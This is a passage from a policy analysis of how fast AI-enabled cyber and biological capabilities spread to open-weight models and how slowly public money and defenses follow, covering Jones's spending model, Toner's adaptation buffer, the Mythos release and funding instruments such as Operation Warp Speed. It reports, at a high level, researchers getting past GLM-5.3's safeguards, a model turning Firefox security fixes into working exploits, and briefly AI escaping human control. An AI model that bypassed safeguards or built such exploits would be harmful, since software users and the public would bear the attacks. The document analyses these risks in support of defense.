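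The comparison affects which purchases pass the marginal test, though it is qualitative and does not yield a ratio of dollars. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity* warns that attackers may respond to a narrow countermeasure by switching to another disease. Suppose an attack with one virus would kill 100,000 people and an attack with the next-best virus would kill 90,000. A perfect vaccine against the first would save only 10,000 lives if the attackers switched. In practice, switching takes effort, since a smallpox specialist may know little about Ebola. The vaccine also keeps its full value against natural outbreaks, which involve no such substitution.

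Broad defenses avoid the problem because they cover many points at once. Cleaner indoor air, good masks, and tests that can identify any microbe work against diseases that nobody has listed. If more investment on both sides ever comes to favor defenders, it will probably be through measures like these.

### Jones's model of catastrophic AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the marginal rule to a much larger danger. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think that the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as high.

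In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of human extinction. If each of *N* people spends *x*, the remaining risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. The last term has the same form as the one in the hospital example. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

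The table shows the best amount to spend each year. The last two rows come from an investment newsletter, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, which describes the results.

| Assumptions | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Half the baseline risk | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Baseline, but future generations count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain assumptions, and the average optimal spending was above 8 percent of GDP. In most runs, it was worth spending at least 1 percent. In some, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it, the optimal amount was zero.

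The percentages in the March 2025 version look too high given the paper's assumptions. Under those assumptions, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. After Jones's adjustments for age and delay, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth 0.3 years of consumption but costs a full year. Even the first dollar spent returns only about 42 cents in benefits. The 15.8 percent figure appears to come from comparing the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

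If all ten years of cost count, optimal spending in Jones's baseline case is zero, and no spending is worthwhile until the initial risk reaches about 2.4 percent. At a 5 percent risk, optimal spending would be about 8 percent of GDP. A large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites had median risk estimates of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A very large budget can therefore be justified, but only by assuming a risk several times Jones's baseline.

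These models do not estimate how much to spend on biodefense and cyber defense specifically. Jones's August 2025 presentation describes two dangers: people who use AI to do harm, for example by designing a lethal virus, and AI systems that are themselves the threat. A vaccine stockpile does not protect against the second, and much of the money would presumably go to AI safety research. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, nine times the broad count of federal biodefense and cybersecurity spending, but the difference is not a shortfall in those two budgets.

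### The two numbers nobody can estimate well

These economic models all need an estimate of the probability of an attack, and AI has made that probability harder to estimate. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing AI models can already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon. In the Axios article *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a later RAND report's lead author said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Both claims could be right, but neither can be converted into an annual probability of attack.

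The absence of a disaster so far does little to help estimate the risk. Four years without a large AI-assisted biological attack would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly chance as high as 53 percent. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but victims often don't disclose them, and investigators usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

Economic models also lack a figure for the harm that each extra dollar averts. Measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the spending. A hospital that escapes ransomware may have good security, or attackers may never have targeted it. Stockpiles that go unused for decades are even harder to evaluate, especially if they work partly by deterring attackers.

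A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the yearly chance of a pandemic and the share of the harm that spending would avert. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If the chance of a repeat is 1 percent a year, the expected cost is $160 billion a year. Filling the gap in ASPR's countermeasure budget, at $11.2 billion a year, would pay for itself if it averted 7 percent of that harm. If AI doubled the chance, 3.5 percent would be enough. Nobody knows whether the items on ASPR's list would avert 2 percent or 20. At a 1 percent chance, each dollar would prevent about 29 cents of loss if they averted 2 percent, and almost three dollars if they averted 20 percent.

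## How fast capability spreads and how fast money becomes defense

Even a defense that is worth its price can arrive too late. The time available to build it depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and its wide availability. For hacking, the lag is now about half a year. New federal money usually takes around two years to get from an agency's first plans to a signed contract, and building a vaccine factory takes several more years.

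### Why capabilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the spread of AI capabilities to two trends. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer calculations. They write the relationship as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f*ₕ converts that money into calculations, and *f*ₐ converts the calculations into performance, *p*. Both functions improve over time, so a small developer can reach a level of performance that only a large one could afford before. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A large developer also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

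The number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, and the number needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition has halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later and $600,000 after four years. The cost of training one image classifier fell slightly faster, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The rate for language models may be different.

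The biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, because the same progress helps them too, and others follow. But attackers don't have to train their own model if they can run an open-weight one, so in practice the lag depends on how quickly well-funded open-weight developers catch up.

### Toner's case for adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, disagrees with the common view that governments must keep dangerous models away from most people indefinitely. She accepts that AI is getting better at programming and science, and that at some point it could make it much easier to hack a power grid or build a biological weapon. She also accepts that some people will try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that one success could be catastrophic.

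The plan Toner criticizes comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard their models' weights, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. Her main objection is that such a policy has to control a fixed level of capability. Rules aimed at the most advanced models can focus on a few enormous data centers, but the ability to help a novice make smallpox remains just as dangerous when it gets cheaper, so the rules have to reach more and more people.

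Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI controls would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

Her alternative is to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer". A leading model shows what attackers will soon be able to do, and society prepares in the time before that capability spreads. Preparations can include AI tools that find software flaws, as well as protective equipment, disease monitoring and plans for recovering from a cyberattack.

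Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers could delay open releases of new capabilities, which she supports as a limited form of nonproliferation. Better forecasts would also let preparation begin before a capability exists. When she wrote the essay, she thought preparation could already begin for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, and she cited OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

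Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Utilities might also find it extremely hard to change their security practices. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

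The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues depends partly on how long each defense takes. A six-month delay is valuable if engineers can finish most repairs in three months, but it adds little if the defense takes ten years. Pilz and colleagues allow for restricting capabilities that strongly favor attackers, and name biotechnology as a field where better models might not be enough to protect people. The case for restriction is stronger there, though falling costs still make a permanent ban hard to enforce.

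### How long the lag is now

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on a general index built from several tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

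The gap in hacking ability looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, was then the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar range for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. The lower end came from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and the upper end from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to carry a plan through dozens of steps.

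| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

Hacking ability can spread faster than general ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability but four months behind on cyber. Barry's and Raschka's figures differ partly because they tested different models at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available when Barry's analysis appeared.

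Training choices also affect how fast hacking ability spreads. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of writing working attacks, a version trained with the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. The reduction is modest, but it shows that a developer can make a model lag further behind in hacking than in general ability.

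Raschka's lag can be shorter than the adaptation buffer because he counts from a closed model's public release. He leaves out any time when a company had the capability but kept it private. Defenders can use that time if the company tells them about the capability or gives them early access.

### From a test score to real harm

A lag of a few months on a test may correspond to a longer or shorter gap in real attacks. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there could fail against a well-run bank. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and a determined criminal might.

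Public tests can also understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, ran a test closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive them in an update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and asked it to find and exploit the original flaws. For all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, it built web pages that could steal a file from anyone who opened them. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less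 than two days.

The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same method on Google Chrome, and it failed. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including the test setup, so a newcomer's first attack would cost more than $1,000. But the experiment shows that an open-weight model can carry out a serious attack on software that about 200 million people use.

It is less clear whether such abilities have already caused much more damage. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October 2026, known as "Black October", that strained emergency response teams. Lambert saw the strain partly as a sign that defenders were responding.

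### Biology has no reliable lag figure

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model whose developer could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic training make and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025) warned that open-weight models might soon match it, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within four months of its preview. That comparison was of general reasoning, though, and Adler acknowledged that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

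Some later evidence suggests that the gap in biology is also short. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's potentially dangerous biology tasks, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did.

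If biological knowledge spreads to open-weight models as fast as other abilities, with a lag of three to ten months, these models would have matched Claude Opus 4 in that area sometime between August 2025 and March 2026. The period when only closed models could give that level of help has therefore probably ended. A novice with such an open-weight model still may not be able to make a weapon, since nobody has shown that Claude Opus 4 was enough for that.

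### How long public money takes

Federal agencies start planning a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. For fiscal 2028, they started in spring 2026 and sent their plans to the White House budget office around September. The president's request is due in February 2027, and the fiscal year begins that October. If Congress finishes on time and an agency needs six months to choose a supplier, the contract comes in spring 2028. The first large payment might come at the end of that year. A seven-month delay, like the one for CISA's 2026 budget, would push the contract to late 2028.

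The delay also depends on when the capability appears. If a company demonstrates it in August, just before agencies submit their plans, the next available fiscal year begins about 14 months later. If it appears in October, the wait could be two years. Agencies can move faster when they already have flexible money or a contract that covers the work.

### How long biological defenses take

A new vaccine often takes about ten years to develop, and a lack of money can cause much of the delay. Scientists reported in 2005 that an experimental Ebola vaccine had protected monkeys, but large human trials began only after the 2014 epidemic in West Africa. The FDA licensed the vaccine in 2019.

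COVID-19 vaccines came much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 11 months later. But researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and mRNA, and governments agreed to buy doses before the trials had finished. Preparation can shorten the first steps even further, as it did for Ethiopia's Marburg vaccine trial.

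Building a vaccine factory from scratch takes years. In January 2009 the US health department gave Novartis a contract for a flu vaccine factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina. The factory could produce vaccine in an emergency by the end of 2011, and the FDA licensed it for routine production in 2014. Converting an existing plant is much quicker. BioNTech agreed to buy one in Germany in September 2020 and started making its COVID-19 vaccine there about five months later.

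Even buying a finished product can take months. In July 2022, with mpox already spreading, the US government ordered 2.5 million more doses of the Jynneos vaccine, which were due to start arriving late that year. Masks are easier to make, but a government that waits for a pandemic to buy them has to compete with other countries for supplies and then get them to hospitals.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that biology is fundamentally harder to defend than software. A few weeks of early access to a new model might let a software company repair the flaws the model finds, but that would not be long enough to create a vaccine, a monitoring network or a stockpile.

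### How long patches take

AI can now find a software flaw in hours, but people need much longer to confirm it, write a patch and install the patch everywhere.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that serious flaws found by its Claude Mythos Preview model took two weeks on average to patch. This average probably understates the time needed, because it can only include patched flaws. At the time, 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched.

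Researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to install the patch. But withholding the details may no longer protect users, because the Firefox attacks show that an AI model can work out the flaw from the patch. GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took 12 hours, while Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week.

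Large organizations often need weeks to fix known software flaws. Verizon found in its 2024 review of data breaches that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that CISA had listed as already used by attackers. Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, but the WannaCry ransomware still used it that May to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

Old industrial equipment takes the longest to secure. A power station can't restart a control system whenever a patch arrives, so engineers may wait for a planned shutdown, which might come once a year or less often. The manufacturer also has to check that the patch won't interfere with the machinery. Controllers can stay in use for 20 years, sometimes long after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Once support ends, the owner has to replace them or cut them off from the internet. Changing a default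 password or disconnecting an exposed device can take an afternoon, so these are among the few useful measures for such equipment that fit easily within the buffer.

### A capability first shown in January 2026

The timeline combines these delays for a hypothetical capability that a leading company first demonstrated in January 2026. It compares work that needed new money from the usual budget process with work that began immediately because the money was already available.

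| Date | Spread of the capability | New money | Work begun in January with existing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | One leading company has it | Agencies have already submitted their 2027 plans | Engineers start looking for flaws |
| April 2026 | Open-weight models have it if the lag is 3 months | The president publishes the 2027 request | Organizations have installed about half of the first patches |
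| July–August 2026 | Open-weight models have it if the lag is 6–7 months | Congress is still working on the 2027 bills | Existing vaccines start to arrive; some power stations are waiting for a shutdown |
| November 2026 | Open-weight models have it if the lag is 10 months | A stopgap law funds the agencies | A vaccine as fast as those for COVID-19 is nearly ready |
| October 2027 | Widely available | Earliest regular 2028 appropriation | Yearly shutdowns have allowed more industrial patching |
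| Spring 2028 | Widely available | First contracts from the 2028 budget | A vaccine factory is still under construction |
| Early 2029 | Widely available | Suppliers are delivering existing products | The factory can produce vaccine in an emergency |

Money requested in response to the capability would have bought nothing before the capability spread, even with a ten-month lag. The one opportunity to act sooner arose by accident, because Congress was late with CISA's 2026 budget and could have added money as late as April 30. If the capability took until July or August to spread, CISA would then have had three or four months to pay for extra help through existing contracts.

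Money that was already available could have done much more. It could have paid for scans, urgent patches, extra staff and perhaps some masks or vaccines, but it could not have replaced much industrial equipment or built a vaccine factory. The vaccine in the November row would also need earlier research to build on, a known target and factories ready to make it.

### What the response to Mythos achieved

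The release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was an unusually clear test of the adaptation buffer. Anthropic (2026) announced the model on April 7 and said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model private but gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing. On June 2, it extended the program to about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

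According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House issued an executive order in early June that set up voluntary government testing of models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. None of these decisions provided money to repair computers.

Other officials focused on preparation. In late June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, according to Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren thought the agencies were right to assume that restrictions could no longer keep such capabilities from attackers.

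The buffer lasted less than five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back its weights for two weeks. The company presented the model as a tool for defenders but acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete attacks on its own. They got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests, depending on the technique.

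Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports their main conclusion. It is less certain that GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos. Counting the six-to-seven-month lag back from October gives roughly the date of the Mythos announcement, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives the previous winter, when the best models were weaker.

The restriction probably didn't slow the spread much, because five months is within the range AISI had measured for earlier models, which companies had sold to the public. The restriction's main benefit was to keep attackers from using Mythos itself while other developers caught up. Schneier disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, even this benefit was small. AISI's tests suggest otherwise, since Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated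 network attacks.

Well-staffed defenders used the time best. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own important systems, 400 of them serious. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These companies had engineers who knew the code and could begin work immediately.

Open-source projects got much less done. In September, when GLM-5.3's weights were already public, Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of its findings to maintainers. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the remaining findings may be false alarms that need no fix.

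Even a good response may not be enough. Mozilla made many repairs to Firefox with Mythos, but GLM-5.3 could still break into later versions. The attacks on the most recent versions also used a flaw nobody had disclosed. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on October 27.

Public funding did not increase in time. Congress cut CISA's funding three weeks after the Mythos announcement, and the agency ended its free assessments in late August, just as GLM-5.3's weights became available.

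### Which defenses have to come first

The next table shows how early a government has to decide to pay for each defense, calculated as the time needed to obtain the money plus the time needed to build the defense, minus the diffusion lag. It assumes a lag of seven months and, for the usual budget process, 27 months from decision to contract, as in the January 2026 example.

| Defense | Time to put in place | Head start needed with money available | Head start needed through the usual budget |
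|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ordinary computers | 3 months | None | 23 months |
| Buy more of an existing vaccine | 6 months | None | 26 months |
| Patch equipment at a yearly shutdown | Up to 12 months | 5 months | 32 months |
| Replace old industrial controllers | 24 months | 17 months | 44 months |
| Build a vaccine factory | 36 months | 29 months | 56 months |
| Develop a new vaccine at normal speed | 10 years | More than 9 years | More than 11 years |

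The head start is the time before the capability first appears, so forecasts can be as valuable as a longer diffusion lag. The building times are rough estimates, and the two years for industrial controllers is a guess, but the order of the list would stay the same even if they were fairly far off. If the lag doubled to 14 months, a new factory whose builders already had the money would still be more than a year late.

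Vaccine research, factories, disease monitoring and replacements for old industrial equipment need funding before anyone demonstrates the dangerous capabilities they are meant to counter. In biology, where leading models may already have passed an important threshold, waiting for a clearer demonstration could leave defenders too little time. Defenses that work against many diseases reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong one.

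Software repairs can wait until a model finds the flaws, but the people who will make and install them need to be hired and trained beforehand. A town that still has to request money, recruit a specialist and teach that person how its water system works will not be ready within a six-month buffer, and neither will a government that is only starting to build a vaccine factory.

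## Ways to raise and release the money sooner

Governments tend to fund preparedness just after a disaster and then lose interest, a cycle that pandemic experts call "panic and neglect". The United States spent well under $1 billion on civilian biodefense in fiscal 2001. After the anthrax letters that autumn, federal biodefense spending, including the military's, was $5–7 billion a year from fiscal 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush’s FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*.

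The total stayed in that range until at least 2008, but money for state and hospital preparedness was already falling. The Hospital Preparedness Program had about $515 million in fiscal 2004 and has $240 million now, a drop of nearly three-quarters after inflation. A lump sum can also make funding appear to rise sharply. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) shows a 39 percent increase in the request for 2009, but about 87 percent of it was Project BioShield money from a law passed years earlier.

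Congress responded to later outbreaks at very different speeds.

| Emergency | White House request | Amount Congress provided | Time from request to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion | 6 weeks |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 7 months |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion | 11 days |
| COVID-19, 2022 | $22.5 billion | Nothing | – |

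Some of the 2014 money paid for five years of work abroad. As it ran out in early 2018, the CDC planned to scale back outbreak prevention in 39 of 49 countries, although Congress later added some funding. The surge in funding during COVID-19 has also faded. Friedrichs's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* presents a bipartisan working group's proposals to "reverse the decline of the biodefense enterprise".

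### What stop-start funding does to suppliers and staff

Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 flu pandemic. Hospitals then went back to cheaper imported masks, and the company laid off workers and nearly went bankrupt. In 2020 its owner was reluctant to expand again without long-term orders.

Idle vaccine factories lose skilled people. In 2012 the health department began paying Emergent BioSolutions to keep a Baltimore plant ready for a pandemic, but the plant had little to make in the meantime. During COVID-19 it had to produce bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. In early 2021, material from one vaccine contaminated the other and spoiled up to 15 million doses. House investigators later put the total destroyed at nearly 400 million doses and blamed inexperienced staff and high turnover, among other things.

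State and local health departments lost at least 38,000 jobs between the 2008 recession and 2020, according to Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press. An emergency grant can pay for replacements, but experienced people are reluctant to take a job that ends with the grant.

### Four ways to have money ready

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | When money moves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
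| Emergency appropriation | A crisis that Congress recognizes | Congress and the president | Days to months after a request | It comes after the harm starts, or never |
| Standing reserve fund | Usually an official declaration | A cabinet secretary or agency head | Within days | Congress leaves it nearly empty |
| Advance purchase commitment | A company meets the agreed terms | The agency that signs the contract | On delivery, or at milestones before it | The company runs out of cash, or the buyer cancels |
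| Multi-year or no-year money | The agency has a use for it | The agency | As soon as a contract is ready | Congress takes back what is unspent |

**Emergency appropriations** can be very large, but they depend on visible harm. In 2020 Congress acted within days because people were dying. A test showing that a new AI model can break into hospital networks is less likely to move Congress, even though it may come months before criminals get the same ability.

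**Reserve funds** can provide money sooner, but only if they already hold enough. The health secretary has had a Public Health Emergency Fund since 1983, but it held about $57,000 when Zika arrived in 2016, so the administration had to use money left over from Ebola. A newer CDC fund worked better, with up to $105 million available for COVID-19 about a month before the first emergency law passed. That helped with tests and travel screening but was far too little to develop a vaccine.

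Cyber defense has a small equivalent. A 2021 law provided $100 million over five years for CISA to help victims of a "significant incident" once the homeland security secretary declares one. The secretary can do so only after an attack or when one looks imminent, so the fund is poorly suited to gradual preparation.

Congress could instead write a trigger based on AI capability. A reserve might open when a government laboratory confirms that any model has completed a simulated attack on a whole network. Claude Mythos Preview had done this in the UK AI Security Institute's tests by May 22, 2026, about three months before the weights of a comparable model became public. Three months is enough time to extend existing contracts and repair many ordinary computers. The test would be hard to choose because a threshold that is too low would use up the fund on false alarms. Officials could also come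 under political pressure to delay a finding.

**Advance purchase commitments** give companies a reason to invest before there is a market. BioShield began as one of the largest. Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for ten years from fiscal 2004, so companies could expect the government to still have the money when their products were ready.

The promise of a government purchase was not enough for VaxGen, a small California company. In 2004 the US health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from it for $877.5 million, with almost no payment until delivery. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline for starting a trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. That same month Congress created BARDA to support companies during development, and allowed BioShield to make some payments before delivery.

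Congress also moved well over $1 billion of the BioShield fund to other uses, including flu preparedness and BARDA's research. When the fund's ten years ended, Congress switched BioShield to yearly appropriations, starting with $255 million for 2014, compared with an average of about $560 million a year under the original fund. A company planning a ten-year project now has to guess how much Congress will provide each year.

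A purchase commitment works best when the science is nearly finished. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to supplement the price poor countries paid for pneumococcal vaccines, and manufacturers began large deliveries the next year. The vaccines already existed in some form, so companies mainly needed a reason to build capacity. A commitment would work less well for an antiviral against an unknown virus, which is much further from delivery.

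**Multi-year and no-year money** removes the rush to spend before September 30 and lets an agency sign longer contracts. But a large unspent balance looks like waste. In 2023 Congress took back roughly $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money as part of a deal on the federal debt limit. Some of that money may no longer have had a good use, but a reserve is meant to sit unspent, so the law has to protect its balance from such deals.

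### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed combined several of these instruments. The health and defense departments announced it in May 2020, with a goal of 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021. Congress had provided almost $10 billion that the program could use. The health news site STAT later reported that officials moved roughly another $10 billion from money meant partly for hospitals. Emergency laws gave them the unusual discretion to do this.

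The partnership had obligated at least $20 billion by March 14, 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The partnership backed six vaccines built on three technologies. If each had an even chance of success and the results were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 98 percent. The results were not fully independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein, but a manufacturing or safety problem with one technology would not have ruined the others.

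Each company's first production award was for 100 million doses.

| Company | First production award | When the government paid | FDA authorization by March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | $1.0 billion | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | None |
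| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | None |

The milestone payments let companies build production lines and make doses while trials were still running. A company normally waits for the results because it loses its factory investment if the trial fails, but here the government took on much of that risk. Companies also combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, as GAO described in an earlier audit. None of this required the FDA to skip the large final trials.

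The government didn't always have to pay early. Pfizer was big enough to finance its own development, so the promise of $19.50 a dose was sufficient. Moderna, which was much smaller, received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development. In August it got a production contract at $12.25 a dose, plus $3 a dose if it won authorization by the end of January. Paying early also gave the government access to factories. The other five companies let officials in to watch for problems, but Pfizer did not.

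The three companies without authorization in March 2021 held first production awards worth $4.6 billion, more than half of the $8.75 billion total. Novavax won authorization in July 2022, after most Americans had received other vaccines. AstraZeneca and Sanofi never won it in the United States. The government probably lost less than the full value of these awards, because the contracts let it stop work and it gave AstraZeneca doses to other countries. But the $4.6 billion excludes earlier development money and later orders. Even a $4.6 billion loss would be about 0.03 percent of the $16 trillion that Cutler and Summers estimated COVID-19 would cost the country.

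The program was weaker at getting people vaccinated. GAO found that states often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. Congress did not provide the $8.75 billion for distributing and giving the vaccines until December 27, 2020, two weeks after the first injections. By March 27, 2021, health workers had given about 148 million doses. The program missed its original goal by several months but still delivered faster than any earlier vaccine effort.

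### What would not carry over to a threat that has not struck

Warp Speed targeted a known virus and drew on years of research into related viruses, advantages that a government preparing for an engineered virus does not have.

It also had patients, because COVID-19 was spreading everywhere. The large trials finished within months because enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill for researchers to see a difference. A vaccine against a disease that nobody has can't be tested this way, so the FDA would have to rely on animal data, as it can for anthrax. Emergency authorization might be available, since the law allows it for a serious potential threat, but the FDA would rightly accept less risk for healthy people who may never be exposed to the disease.

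Demand was certain too, because every rich country wanted doses, so even a badly priced order looked cheap. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority over other customers for scarce supplies. Those customers would object more if the emergency were hypothetical.

The contracts carry over much better. Before an outbreak, an agency can back several technologies, pay for progress, keep the right to stop, and reserve factory space. Less of this applies to cyber defense, because no single product protects 40,000 small water systems. The nearest equivalent would be contracts that keep engineers available to make many repairs at once.

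### Cash, credits and promises from AI companies

AI developers have offered large sums for defense in 2026, mostly in the form of their own products.

| Commitment | Headline amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | $104 million | Up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in cash |
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | $35 million | Model credits |
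| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and technical support |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Up to £200 million | Credits, model access and technical support |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Future spending on AI resilience and on curing disease |

Cash made up less than 4 percent of Glasswing's original funding, and the rest was $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security programs through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. A scan in which the model read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, so the credits would pay for almost 27,000 such scans.

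The shortage was in checking and repairing flaws, not in scanning for them. If each flaw cost $2,000 to check and repair, the $4 million in cash would cover about 2,000 of the more than 26,000 possible flaws from Anthropic's scans. In August the company added the Defender Advantage Fund, which *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as grants for patching as well as scanning. These grants are also credits, which may help if the model can write good patches, but a maintainer still has to review each one.

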